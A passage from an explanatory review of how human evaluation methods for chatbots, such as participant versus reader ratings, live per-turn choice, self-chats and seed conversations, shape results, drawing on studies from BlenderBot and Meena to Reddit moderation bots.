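| Readers | Correctness | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Partners rated DynoNet clearly more cooperative than the other two, while readers hardly distinguished it from the rule-based bot. The written comments help explain this. Partners complained that the rule-based bot didn't listen or understand. Readers gave credit for frequent questions and prompt answers, and paid less attention to what the bot was asking about. They also took informal touches such as "hiya" as signs of a human, whereas partners cared more about whether the other player remembered what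 they had said. He et al. suspected that readers were not fully engaged in the dialogue.

Readers could judge correctness better than players because they had the partner's list and could check whether the partner was telling the truth, while players could not see the list and could only guess. Readers gave the highest correctness score to the rule-based bot, which never lied.

### Watching and listening

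Outside raters can watch a conversation on video instead of reading a transcript. In *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators*, Komatani, Takeda and Okada (2023) used recordings of people chatting in Japanese with an animated character, whose lines a hidden operator selected. Sixty participants watched their own recordings straight afterwards and marked how much they had enjoyed each exchange. Five outsiders also watched the recordings and rated the participants' enjoyment in the same way.

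The correlation between a participant's ratings and the outsiders' average rating averaged 0.43 but ranged from 0.01 to 0.79, so the outsiders' ratings closely tracked some participants' enjoyment and were almost unrelated to that of others.

A larger group of 155 participants also answered 18 questions about rapport, meaning how well the two speakers got on. The outsiders' average correlated with the participants' answers at 0.34. That is close to Svikhnushina and Pu's 0.32, but noise in the outsiders' ratings lowered it much less. Komatani's outsiders were fairly consistent as a panel (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this, was between 0.81 and 0.88), so correcting for their remaining noise would raise the correlation only to about 0.37. The outsiders largely shared an impression of the conversation that often differed from the participant's.

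They came closest on whether the conversation was unsatisfying (0.38), engrossing (0.35) or boring (0.32). They did worst on whether it was friendly (0.13), positive (0.09) or cooperative (0.07). Boredom may be easier for an outsider to see than warmth, at least when people are being polite to a cartoon character.

Komatani and colleagues also argued that outsiders judge by a simple overall impression. A single underlying score, roughly from good to bad, accounted for 79% of the variation in the outsiders' answers and 48% in the participants'. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the outsiders' answers were averages over five people, and averaging removes individual quirks. Müller and colleagues found a similar halo effect in readers, whose satisfaction, trust and intention to use the system largely merged into one judgement. Participants show this effect too. In *How Stylistic Similarity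 Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, users' own ratings of how much they liked a conversation and how engaging it was correlated at 0.80.

### Are expert listeners good enough?

In *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013) reached a very different conclusion from Svikhnushina and Pu. Thirty-eight people made 128 calls to a telephone system for bus information and rated their satisfaction after each exchange. Advanced students of computer science and engineering, acting as experts, later listened to the recordings and rated each exchange from the caller's point of view. The two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.5, which counts near misses as partial agreement, and a rank correlation of 0.66. The ratings still differed significantly, but Ultes and colleagues considered them similar enough to recommend the cheaper expert ratings.

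One reason for the better agreement may be that a bus caller has a plain goal. An expert who hears the system misunderstand a street name three times can easily tell how the caller feels. The rating procedure also helped, because every call had to begin with the top score of 5, so the caller and the expert always started in agreement.

In the same paper, Ultes and colleagues trained programs to predict callers' ratings from data such as the number of failed speech recognitions. They scored each program by averaging its accuracy at each of the five rating levels, so guessing would score 20%. The best program trained on callers' ratings scored 50%, while none trained on experts' ratings scored above 35% at predicting callers' ratings. Expert ratings may be adequate for spotting a call that is going badly, but they leave out a good deal of information about the caller.

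### A newer comparison

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* repeats the comparison with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Three readers re-rated 96 conversations. The correlation between how much users liked a conversation and how much readers liked it was only 0.14 when users had talked about an emotional experience, and 0.35 when the topic was factual, such as the history of the piano. With only about 50 conversations of each kind, the difference between the two correlations is uncertain. Both are low, however, so users' opinions are evidently still hard to judge from a transcript, even with better chatbots.

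The readers had to answer as if they were the users. In the factual conversations, their scores for the system's consistency correlated with users' liking at 0.47, compared with 0.35 for their direct guesses about liking. Readers might predict users' liking better by reporting what they can see than by imagining themselves in the user's place, though 46 conversations are too few to be sure.

Users' and readers' answers about whether the system's speaking style resembled the user's were not reliably related. GPT-4o's scores for style similarity agreed better with readers' answers than with users', as did GPT-4's scores for the moderators.

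### A test with a right answer

In a Turing test, a questioner chats with a hidden witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Unlike a rating of empathy, this judgment has a right answer, so when participants and readers disagree, we can check who is right. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) showed each of 500 Turing test transcripts, half of them with human witnesses, to about ten students.

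The original questioners had been right 64.8% of the time, but the students were right only 48.6% of the time, no better than chance. The students judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 78% of cases and actual humans to be human in 58.2%, but they recognised ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 85% of the time.

The obvious explanation for the difference is that a questioner can follow up a suspicious answer, while a reader has only the questions somebody else asked. But Rathi and colleagues point out that the two groups also came from different populations. The questioners came through social media, while the readers were undergraduates who each read 50 transcripts for course credit. Readers also could not see how long the witness took to reply. The students' success in identifying ELIZA as a machine suggests that they were making some effort.

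The text contained more evidence than the students used. A statistical method classified 69% of the transcripts correctly by measuring how a language model's probability for a message changes when a few words change. That is slightly better than the questioners did, but the researchers set the method's threshold on the same transcripts, which inflates its accuracy.

The students were less accurate on longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues think this happened because questioners could stop once they were sure, so the easy cases produced short conversations. The same problem can affect any comparison of participants with readers, because the participant has already shaped the conversation that the reader judges.

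### Why do the ratings differ?

Inattention explains part of the gap. Svikhnushina and Pu had to discard a quarter of their readers' work, readers in the friend-finding study looked at surface features, and GPT-4 and the statistical Turing-test method picked up things in the text that human readers had missed. Better instructions, better pay or more readers should reduce this part of the gap.

They would help less with Komatani's outsiders, who shared an impression but missed what participants felt. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) describes a related result from Troiano and colleagues, who asked people to write about an event that had caused them a particular emotion. Readers agreed more with each other than with the writer about how the writer had appraised the event. Readers who agree may be relying on the same stereotype of how such a person would feel.

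Participants know things the transcript doesn't show, including what they wanted from the conversation. Suppose Nora asks a chatbot about her greyhound, who howls when she leaves for work, but doesn't mention that she is wondering whether to give him up. If the chatbot provides a sound training plan, readers might rate it highly while Nora gives it a low score. Researchers could test this explanation cheaply by telling some readers what the participant had hoped to get and checking whether their ratings moved closer to the participant's. None of the studies above did so.

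Participants also notice how a conversation affects them. The best evidence is the moderator study, where readers and participants differed on the effects of the GPT-4 bots but agreed about their feedback. Komatani and colleagues' results hint that some people hide these effects more than others. Outsiders agreed more closely about participants who described themselves as agreeable, perhaps because such people try harder to show what they feel.

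There is less evidence on how the effort of conversing affects ratings. In one conversation from *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, a user wrote fairly formally about preparing their taxes, and the system answered with "Ah" and "huh". The user gradually became more casual. Readers rated the similarity of their styles 4.33 out of 5, while the user rated it 2. The researchers suggest that the user had felt the strain of adapting, while readers saw that the two ended up sounding alike. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one conversation. Effort could also raise ratings if people prefer to think they spent their time well.

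Averaging the readers' scores makes the two groups look more different than they are. In that study's emotional conversations, users' scores for liking had a standard deviation of 1.31, against 0.79 for the readers' averages. One annoyed user can give a 1, but three readers average 1 only if all three give a 1. But averaging does not by itself bring two bots' mean scores closer together, so it can't explain why the moderator bots' scores converged.

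Participants might also rate the same conversation differently on another day. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, asks annotators to predict participants' answers. One annotator accidentally received a conversation they had held themselves weeks earlier. They matched their own earlier yes-or-no answers 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.4% for other people's conversations. On choices between two replies, they did slightly worse with their own conversation (60.0% against 63.6%), and they failed to reproduce their rating of how well the replies had fitted. This was one person and one conversation, but it suggests that having participants regularly re-rate their own transcripts would be a useful control. Researchers would then know how much agreement to expect from anyone else.

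### Whose rating counts?

The participant's rating is the one that counts for satisfaction, as Finch and Choi argued, and a reader can only predict it. Readers' predictions can be good enough to compare systems that differ greatly, as the 0.97 suggests, but they are of little use for judging one person's conversation.

In practice, many participants never give a rating. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to score 8,880 customer-support conversations at a consumer-goods company. Customers who had not answered the company's survey appeared less satisfied than those who had, with average scores of 2.91 and 3.62, so a company that relied on the survey would probably overrate its service. The model's scores have the same weaknesses as other readers' ratings, but transcripts are the only evidence available for customers who didn't answer the survey.

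Participants are often poor judges of accuracy, however, because they asked the question without knowing the answer. If a chatbot tells Nora to calm Biscuit with ibuprofen, she may thank it warmly and give it a 5. A vet who reads the transcript will correctly give it the lowest score available, because ibuprofen is poisonous to dogs. Participants can also misjudge other kinds of harm, as well as flattery, which people can enjoy without being better off.

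But readers need the right knowledge or information to catch errors. Another dog owner might also miss the problem with the ibuprofen. The friend-finding readers judged correctness well because they had the list in front of them, and without it they would have judged no better than the partner, who was guessing.

It is harder to decide whether participants or observers should rate fairness. A user whom a moderator has just rebuked knows whether the rebuke felt fair, but is also a party to the dispute. Cho and colleagues point out that moderation affects the people who watch it as well as the person it addresses. Observers' ratings are therefore part of the result on a public forum, where a moderator has to seem fair to them as well as to the offender. Rathi and colleagues make a similar point about detecting machines online, where far more people read a conversation than take part in it.

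Evaluators can therefore match their questions to what each group can know, asking participants about their goals and reactions and informed readers about errors, fairness and danger. They should report the answers separately. If Nora gives the conversation a 5 and the vet gives it a 1, an average of 3 would make the chatbot look mediocre, even though it gives dangerous advice in a way that people like.

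## Does the method change which model wins?

Researchers usually evaluate chatbots to find out which one is better, so a difference in scores matters most when it changes the winner, as it sometimes does. Adiwardana and colleagues needed a version of DialoGPT to compare with their own chatbot, Meena. They first tried the version with 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which had reportedly done best when people rated single replies. In a quick preliminary check, it seemed noticeably worse in longer conversations than the version with 762 million, so they used the larger one. In a more systematic test of five evaluation methods, the same model almost always won regardless of the method, but its margin varied enormously.

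### Five methods, four chatbots

In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), Smith, Hsu and colleagues tested the methods on BlenderBot, a chatbot that Roller, Dinan and colleagues introduced in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020). The main version had 2.7 billion parameters and a minimum reply length of 20 tokens, or word pieces. Its makers at Facebook trained it on Reddit discussions, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on smaller collections of purpose-made dialogues. Smith and colleagues compared it with three variants: one without the minimum length, one with 90 million parameters, and one without the fine-tuning.

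These models were superseded long ago. BlenderBot could take in only 128 tokens of earlier conversation, so its win rates don't show how current models would do. But the methods are still in use. In the 2025 emotional-support study, four graduate students picked a reply at every turn, which is essentially the same procedure as one of the five methods.

In that procedure, which I call live per-turn choice, a crowdworker plays a character described in two sentences. The worker opens with a fixed "Hi!", and each side speaks six times. At each of the chatbot's turns, the worker sees one reply from each model, in random order, picks the better one and types a reason. The chosen reply becomes part of the conversation, the worker answers it, and both models write their next replies from this shared history.

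Suppose the worker says that her greyhound howls when she leaves. One model asks how long he is alone, and the other says it loves hiking. She picks the question and answers "six hours". The second model now continues from a sensible question it never asked, so it doesn't have to recover from its own remark about hiking.

In two other live methods, the worker talks to a single model, marks each reply as engaging, human-like, interesting or none of these, and scores the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. In the last two methods, which are static, workers read two complete transcripts side by side and choose the better speaker. One method uses conversations between people and models, and the other uses self-chats.

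The table gives the main BlenderBot's win rate against each variant. The first three columns of figures show which model the workers preferred, and the last shows which one they found more human.

| Method | No minimum length | Smaller model | No fine-tuning | No fine-tuning, "more human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live, choosing between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% | 93% |
| Reading paired human-model transcripts | 77% | 56% | 70% | 54% |
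| Reading paired self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% | 61% |
| Live with one model, rating each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% | 62% |
| Live with one model, rating the whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% | 73% |

Smith and colleagues asked about preference, humanness and interestingness for every pair, which gave 45 win rates. The main BlenderBot was ahead in 44. The exception is its 49% against the smaller model, which is not a clear disagreement because live per-turn comparisons used about 38 conversations on average, too few to distinguish 49% from 56% or 60%.

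### Where does the 93% come from?

The fine-tuned model scored 93% on preference when people chose between responses at each turn of a live conversation, but only 70% when they compared paired transcripts. Several things changed at once, so the difference may not be entirely due to live conversation.

One is the counting. To get 93%, Smith and colleagues dropped the first pair of replies and gave each conversation to the model that won most of the remaining five. On individual replies, workers chose the fine-tuned model 82% of the time, or 80% with the first pair included. A majority rule enlarges any advantage. If each of five choices independently goes to the better model with probability 0.82, its chance of winning at least three is

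P = 10(0.82³)(0.18²) + 5(0.82⁴)(0.18) + 0.82⁵ ≈ 0.96

So arithmetic is enough to explain the climb from 82% to 93%.

Counting can't fully explain the difference, because someone who reads a transcript also sees several replies before giving a verdict. If readers could recognise the better reply 82% of the time, they should have done better than 70%. But their comparison was harder, because the two transcripts usually concern different topics and people, whereas in live per-turn choice both models answer the same message. A model in a transcript may therefore look dull because its partner was dull.

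In the live ratings of single models, which lacked this matching, the fine-tuned model's win rates were only 64% and 71%, so live contact alone does not explain the 93%.

These two figures, however, understate the difference the workers noticed. Smith and colleagues converted separate ratings into win rates by repeatedly drawing ratings from each model and checking which were higher. The average ratings for the whole conversation were far apart, at 4.19 and 3.30 out of 5, but the ratings within each model had standard deviations of about 0.8 to 1.3. If both sets of ratings followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.89 would produce a win rate of only about 74%. Different workers rated different conversations, so differences in their taste and strictness hide much of the gap between the models.

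There is some evidence that live conversation affects humanness ratings. The fine-tuned model's win rate was 73% when workers talked to one model without seeing the other, but 54% when readers compared two transcripts. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is more obvious during a conversation than in a transcript. On preference, the two methods gave win rates of 71% and 70%, so live conversation made no visible difference.

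Researchers could better separate these causes with a sixth method, in which readers see a recorded live conversation with both candidate replies at every turn and choose between them. If readers also chose the fine-tuned model about 82% of the time, the matched replies would explain its large lead. If they chose it closer to 70% of the time, live contact would explain more of the lead.

### Greetings and last impressions

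Workers could learn little about the models from the first replies. After the fixed "Hi!", the smaller BlenderBot usually greeted the worker back, while the main model did so much less often. Workers preferred the main model's first reply to the smaller model's only 26% of the time. Against the variant without fine-tuning, the main model's share of worker preferences rose from 70% on the first reply to 89% on the sixth. Against the variant without a minimum length, it rose from 40% to 72%.

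Smith and colleagues left out the first reply in live per-turn choice and the first two in the single-model ratings. Discounting greetings makes sense, but they also chose these cut-offs because the cut-offs best separated the models in favour of the one they expected to win. This makes the methods look somewhat more sensitive than they would be for a researcher who had to set the cut-offs in advance.

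Later replies seemed to count for more in the overall score. Smith and colleagues used a regression to estimate how strongly each per-reply rating was associated with the final rating, and later replies generally had larger coefficients. They interpret this as a possible recency effect, meaning that people remember the end of a conversation best. Raters may also sensibly give less weight to opening greetings.

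### How much work did a clear result take?

Workers spent an average of 5.73 hours on each pair of models and each question with live per-turn choice, and 6.03 hours with paired transcripts. Live ratings of a single model took 4.39 hours per model but covered all three questions at once.

Smith and colleagues also estimated how many hours each method would need to reach statistical significance. Methods that produced higher win rates generally needed fewer hours, so the quickest method depended on which models were being compared. Live per-turn choice was quickest for models that differed in fine-tuning, paired transcripts for those that differed in reply length, and whole-conversation ratings or paired transcripts for those that differed in size.

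They did not use the majority rule for these estimates because one verdict per conversation gives far fewer data points than one per reply. The majority rule also made the results less stable. When they divided the size comparison into 45-minute blocks of work, the standard deviation of the win rate across blocks was 24 percentage points under the majority rule and 8 points when they counted individual replies. The majority rule, which produced the 93% figure, is therefore a poor choice for a small study.

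### When both replies are good

Live per-turn choice forces people to pick a winner even when they like both replies or neither. Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, compared this forced choice with a version in which workers could accept one reply, both or neither. If a worker accepted both, the program continued with one at random. If the worker accepted neither, it either picked one at random or asked the worker to write a better one.

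The four chatbots tested were built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The baseline was a large model fine-tuned on dialogues that mixed personality, empathy and knowledge. One opponent was a smaller model with the same fine-tuning, and the other two were large models fine-tuned on different conversations about factual topics. The figures below show how often workers chose or accepted each model's reply, with the baseline first.

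| Opponent | Forced choice | Accept any, random fallback | Accept any, worker can write a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, Topical Chat data | 62% to 38% | 58% to 48% | 58% to 46% |
| Large model, Wizard of Wikipedia data | 62% to 38% | 57% to 51% | 54% to 48% |
| Smaller model, same data | 61% to 39% | 57% to 45% | 57% to 45% |

The baseline won every time, but when workers could accept both replies, its lead over the Wikipedia model shrank from 24 points to 6 and was no longer significant. Liu and colleagues warn that a forced choice can exaggerate small differences. That is plausible, since a forced choice counts a slight preference between two good replies as much as a preference for a sensible reply over a nonsensical one.

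Chance may have contributed, though. In the version with a random fallback, workers accepted both replies on 14% of turns. On the turns where they accepted only one, the baseline won about 54% of the time, still well short of 62%. The forced choice against the Wikipedia model involved only 21 conversations, so a few workers with unusual tastes could have accounted for much of the difference.

Liu and colleagues also concluded that the forced choice was more sensitive because it needed only 196 turns, against 667 when workers could accept several replies. This comparison is misleading. The usual formula for a forced choice, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

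n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

where d is the winner's distance from 50%. With d = 0.10, n is 196, but that is a 60–40 split, in which the two models are 20 points apart. The 667 turns were meant to detect a gap of 10 points. To detect a 55–45 split, a forced choice would need about 784.

The winner changed when workers talked to one model at a time and marked each reply as appropriate or not. They approved 94% of the smaller model's replies and 87% of the baseline's, although the baseline had beaten the smaller model in all three paired versions. Liu and colleagues suspect that some workers approved everything, which researchers can't distinguish from real satisfaction. Each model had only 11 to 13 conversations, so two or three generous workers could have put the smaller model first.

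Side-by-side choices also have a position bias. Workers selected the first reply shown 55% of the time and the second 49%. The program shuffled the order, so this shouldn't favour either model over many turns, but it adds noise to a small study.

### Transcripts with no human in them

Smith and colleagues took their side-by-side reading method from *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019). Readers see the models' messages in colour and the human messages in grey, and are encouraged to explain their choice. If a reader fails an easy control question, for example by preferring a weak chatbot to a real person, their answers are removed.

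Li and colleagues also tested the wording of the questions by showing about 20 people the same pair of conversations for each version. On "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", 87.5% gave the same answer, but only 69.6% agreed on which speaker was more boring. They kept the wordings with the most agreement, although people can also agree because they misunderstood a question in the same way.

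This method saves work because researchers can keep old transcripts and compare them with a new model's. Self-chats save more, because nobody has to talk to the model. Li and colleagues compared seven chatbots using both chats with people and self-chats. Six came out in the same order, but the seventh, from Hugging Face, dropped to last place in the self-chats. Readers preferred it to a simple baseline called KV 55% of the time when the two had talked to people, but only 26% of the time when each had talked to itself, because its self-chats quickly deteriorated.

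Deriu and colleagues found the same reversal with Spot The Bot, a method in which different chatbots talk to each other. They cut each conversation off after two, three or five exchanges (one to three in a collection of shorter dialogues) and showed each length to a different group of readers, mixed with conversations between people. A bot won if it passed as human and its partner didn't. KV beat the Hugging Face model in 77% of the comparisons that had a winner, although people who talked to the entrants in a 2018 competition had placed the Hugging Face model among the best.

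This model may have needed a human partner to keep it on track, which would explain both results. But Deriu and colleagues asked who seemed human, whereas the competition asked people how much they had enjoyed the conversation, so the different questions may explain part of the reversal in their study. The self-chat result is stronger evidence because Li and colleagues kept the question the same and changed only the partner.

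The cut-offs in Spot The Bot also show how long a chatbot can pass as human. Deriu and colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after treatment. If readers recognise a bot after three exchanges, it became recognisable somewhere in those three, and if they don't, it "survived" at least that long. Combining many such judgements gives an estimated survival rate for each length. In this analysis, replies that made no sense often went with early detection, while vague replies mostly did not.

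Ghandeharioun and colleagues removed the readers too. They had each of their twelve chatbots hold 100 conversations with itself, ten turns long, and measured features such as emotional tone, similarity of meaning between messages, and the use of questions. Their score for a conversation is

M = λ₀ + λ₁M₁ + λ₂M₂ + …

where each Mᵢ is one feature and each λᵢ is its weight. They chose the weights that best predicted people's ratings of live conversations with the other eleven chatbots, then applied them to the twelfth one's self-chats. The average scores correlated with the live quality ratings at more than 0.7, while earlier automatic measures stayed below 0.5.

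The published correlation between self-chat scores and live ratings can't show that self-chats would identify the better of two similar models. The six film-script chatbots averaged 2.26 out of 7 for quality in live ratings, and the six Reddit ones averaged 2.68. A score that only distinguished the Reddit group from the film-script group would correlate with the live ratings at 0.83. The method also needs live ratings to set its weights, so it can reduce live evaluation but not replace it from the start.

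### BlenderBot against Meena

The best-known dispute over methods began in 2020. In January, Google announced that Meena had outscored every rival chatbot in its live tests. In April, Facebook announced that BlenderBot was better than Meena. Google had not released Meena, so Facebook's researchers could not arrange new conversations with it. Instead, they used ACUTE-EVAL to compare the transcripts Google had published with BlenderBot's. Readers preferred BlenderBot for a long conversation 75% of the time and found it more human 65% of the time.

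Critics objected that the judges had only read the conversations. Michelle Zhou, who runs a chatbot company, told VentureBeat that this was like judging food by its description on the menu. VentureBeat also wrongly reported that nobody had used the chatbot in Facebook's tests. Crowdworkers had held 100 conversations with each version tested, but did not choose the winner.

Pandorabots, another chatbot company, responded with a "Bot Battle", in which its bot Kuki talked to BlenderBot for two weeks. Kuki won 79% of the viewers' votes. This was no better a test of live conversation, since the viewers were watching two bots talk to each other. Pandorabots also used a small version of BlenderBot because the large one would have cost $20,000.

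A more serious problem is that the two bots had talked to different people. Roller and colleagues say Meena's partners were Google employees who knew which bot they were talking to, though Adiwardana and colleagues describe them as crowdworkers. BlenderBot's partners wrote about twice as much per message as Meena's (16.3 tokens versus 8.2). They may have been more talkative to begin with, or BlenderBot may have drawn them out. Readers were told to judge only the bot, but a bot with a talkative partner has more to respond to.

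*LEGOEval* (2021), which presents a toolkit for running such studies, replicated Facebook's result. In its new comparison of 114 judgements, BlenderBot won 72% to 28% on the same question about a long conversation. Readers consistently preferred BlenderBot's transcripts, but this doesn't show whether people would have preferred to talk to it.

Readers found BlenderBot's conversations almost as engaging as conversations between people, 49% to 51%, but Roller and colleagues did not believe the model was anywhere near that good. It used the phrase "do you have" 110 times in its 100 conversations, compared with 6 times in a similar amount of human dialogue. Someone who reads or has only one conversation can't notice this habit.

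BlenderBot's win also depended heavily on the minimum reply length. Without it, the same model tied with Meena 50–50 as a partner for a long conversation and lost 46–54 on humanness. Smith and colleagues later found that workers who saw two replies side by side during a live conversation favoured the longer-winded version almost as strongly as readers did. But workers who talked to one version at a time approved of 70% of the longer version's replies and 71% of the shorter version's. The side-by-side comparison apparently made length matter, whether or not the judge took part in the conversation. People who had talked to BlenderBot and Meena separately might well have rated them about equally.

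## What do seed conversations add, and what do they distort?

The way a live evaluation starts affects what people talk about. When Adiwardana and colleagues tested Meena live, they fixed only an opening greeting. Doğruöz and Skantze (2022), in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, had two annotators sort 50 of those conversations into 39 kinds of everyday talk, such as gossip, making plans and breaking bad news. Both annotators labelled 44 of the 50 as small talk.

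Doğruöz and Skantze blame the arrangement for the small talk, not the low expectations that participants may have had of a chatbot. The participants did know what they were talking to, and *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* points out that some even wrote "Hi Meena!". But when two people talked to each other under nearly the same instructions, 49 of 50 conversations were small talk too. Strangers with no shared history and nothing to decide mostly make small talk, so a researcher who wants to see anything else has to give them more to start from.

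### From a greeting to a real chat log

Researchers can fix in advance anything from one word to a long conversation history. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) compared topics that participants chose with assigned topics. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had new OpenAI models continue real ChatGPT conversations.

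| Starting point | What the researchers fix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare greeting | "Hi!" | Meena's live tests |
| Free topic | Participants must name a topic, but any will do | Ji and colleagues, first condition |
| Prescribed topic | One sentence to talk about | Ji and colleagues, second condition |
| Persona sentences | A few facts about a character | About five statements for each chatbot in the same study |
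| Emotion and situation | What has happened to the character, and how they feel | Svikhnushina and Pu's empathetic chatbots |
| Multi-turn stub | Several messages of an existing exchange | The Reddit arguments of Cho and colleagues |
| Prefix from real logs | A user's conversation up to one of their messages, often including an older model's replies | Williams and colleagues |

Studies often combine these. Smith and colleagues' workers, for example, played a character described in two sentences and also had to open with "Hi!".

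Persona sentences are meant to give a chatbot a consistent personality, but they can make it a worse conversation partner. Ji and colleagues tested five chatbots with and without a persona. Four scored higher without one, and all five did when the researchers repeated the experiment. In the first run, the two best chatbots' scores fell most for staying on topic, from 65 to 48 and from 68 to 44 out of 100. A bot with a list of hobbies may keep returning to them when the other person wants to talk about something else.

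Assigned situations extend an evaluation beyond small talk, but they don't always make it harder. Doğruöz and Skantze had one tester attempt 16 kinds of talk, first with BlenderBot and then with a human stranger who didn't know what was planned. The tester had to keep going even when the replies made no sense. Five readers compared each pair of conversations on a scale from −3 (definitely prefer the bot) to 3 (definitely prefer the human). Their ratings averaged 3.0 for breaking bad news and 0.0 for persuasion.

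The human beat BlenderBot by 1.8 on small talk and by an average of 1.9 on the other 15 kinds of conversation, although readers had earlier found BlenderBot about as engaging as a human. Since the gap was nearly as large on small talk, the move to other kinds of conversation can't be the only reason the human did better this time. It may also have helped that both partners now faced the same tester. There was only one pair of conversations of each kind, so the differences between kinds may be partly luck.

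### Does it matter who chooses the topic?

In Ji and colleagues' first condition, workers typed in a topic before each conversation. Among those who passed the quality checks, 84% chose something they liked. In the second condition, the researchers took a random sentence from the chatbot's persona and told the worker to talk about it. Versions of the chatbot that ran without a persona had never been given that sentence. In both conditions, workers wrote at least ten messages and then rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on seven qualities.

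The average scores of the ten versions correlated at 0.984 between the two conditions. Six versions scored well above the other four in both conditions, and a gap like this can inflate the correlation, as with the empathetic chatbots. But the correlation is still about 0.92 among the top six alone. The ranking changed only slightly, with the largest move from eighth place to tenth.

Prescribing the topic also had little effect on average scores. The ten versions averaged 39.4 with free topics and 41.3 with prescribed ones. This difference was smaller than the one between the first free-topic run and its repeat, which averaged 41.9.

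This result suggests that researchers can standardise topics without changing the ranking, at least for casual chat. But a sentence from a chatbot's persona is an undemanding seed, so the result doesn't show that the ranking would stay the same if researchers prescribed a family quarrel or a medical emergency.

### Starting in the middle of an argument

Cho and colleagues wanted to test five bots meant to calm angry people down, but two strangers who start with a greeting are unlikely to get into a real argument within a few messages. Until somebody misbehaves, a moderator has nothing to do. Recruits could have invented grievances, but each would have invented a different one, and some would have been much milder than others.

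So Cho and colleagues took arguments from Reddit. They searched four large forums, on news, world news, technology and science, for comments that the site had flagged as controversial, and kept threads in which at least two users had replied to each other. GPT-4 then rated how controversial each thread was from 1 to 5. The researchers drew a random sample of the threads that passed, chose 20 good ones by hand and removed the users' identities.

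Each evaluation began with one of these stubs. The bot spoke first, and the participant answered in the role of the comment's author until each had sent three messages. The researchers asked participants to capture that author's attitudes and emotions, and allowed them to be obscene if the author was. They planned to collect 60 conversations per bot, with three participants continuing each stub, but collected about 36 on average.

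The stubs gave all five bots the same insults and produced a rare situation on demand, without exposing real Reddit users to an untested moderator. But they fixed only the beginning of each conversation. In one thread about China's social credit system, a participant told Cosmo-XL that it sounded racist, while a participant who got the Socratic version of GPT-4 compared social credit with American credit scores. The bots' replies may have led to these different answers, and a live test is supposed to reveal such effects.

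Participants had to speak as characters they had not chosen, and this affected the ratings. Those who agreed with their character's views were more likely to report that the bot had made them more cooperative (a correlation of 0.27) and more respectful (0.29), as were those who liked their character. Agreement was almost uncorrelated with how specific or fair they found the bot. Cho and colleagues had instead expected people to defend a character more stubbornly when they agreed with it. If agreement does raise the ratings, stubs with more reasonable speakers would make every moderator look more persuasive. Some participants also said that acting as someone else was emotionally taxing.

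The format also simplified the arguments. A Reddit thread can have many speakers, but only the participant and the bot could write after the stub, so nobody else could take sides or restart the argument.

### Twenty seeds are a small sample

Some arguments are easier to calm than others, so an average over 20 stubs depends partly on which 20 the researchers picked. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let the score of conversation j from seed i be

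yᵢⱼ = μ + sᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the bot's average over all the seeds that might have been used, sᵢ is how far conversations from seed i tend to lie above or below it, and eᵢⱼ is everything else, including the participant's mood and strictness. With S seeds and n conversations per seed, the variance of the bot's average score is

Var(ȳ) = σ²ₛ/S + σ²ₑ/(S × n)

where σ²ₛ is the variance between seeds and σ²ₑ is the remaining variance. The square root of Var(ȳ) is the standard error, which measures how far the average would typically move if the researchers repeated the study with new seeds and new participants.

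Suppose the variance between seeds is 0.3 and the remaining variance is 0.9. Twenty seeds with three conversations each give

√(0.3/20 + 0.9/60) = √0.03 ≈ 0.17

| Seeds | Conversations per seed | Total conversations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 6 | 120 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 0.14 |

Doubling the seeds helps more than doubling the conversations per seed, because it reduces the variance from differences between seeds as well as from differences between conversations on the same seed. With 20 seeds, no number of conversations could bring the standard error below √(0.3/20), or 0.12. A total of 120 conversations across 40 seeds would reach 0.12.

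For a fixed number of conversations, using every seed once gives the most precise average. But researchers then can't tell whether a low rating came from a hard seed or a harsh participant, so a few repeats are useful if they want to know which situations bots handle badly. With 36 conversations per bot, spread evenly over 20 seeds, the standard error in this example would be 0.20.

The formula also assumes that the seeds are a random sample of the situations that matter, but Cho and colleagues took theirs from four forums and then chose among them by hand. Adding more threads from the same forums would make the average more precise, but we would still learn little about arguments between, say, parents at a school.

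### Why every model should get the same seeds

If two bots get different seeds, one may win because its arguments were easier. With separate sets of 20 seeds and three conversations per seed, the difference between the bots' averages has a variance of 0.03 + 0.03, and so a standard error of 0.24. If both bots get the same seeds, and a hard seed lowers both scores equally, the seed effects cancel. Only the remaining variance is left:

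√(2 × 0.9/60) ≈ 0.17

In practice, a seed may suit one model better than another. Suppose 0.1 of the 0.3 between-seed variance is specific to each model and the rest is common to both. Only the common part cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's, and the standard error of the difference is 0.20. This is still smaller than with separate seeds, but a comparison on the same seeds can favour one model if the researchers happen to choose situations that suit it.

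### Replies the model would not have written

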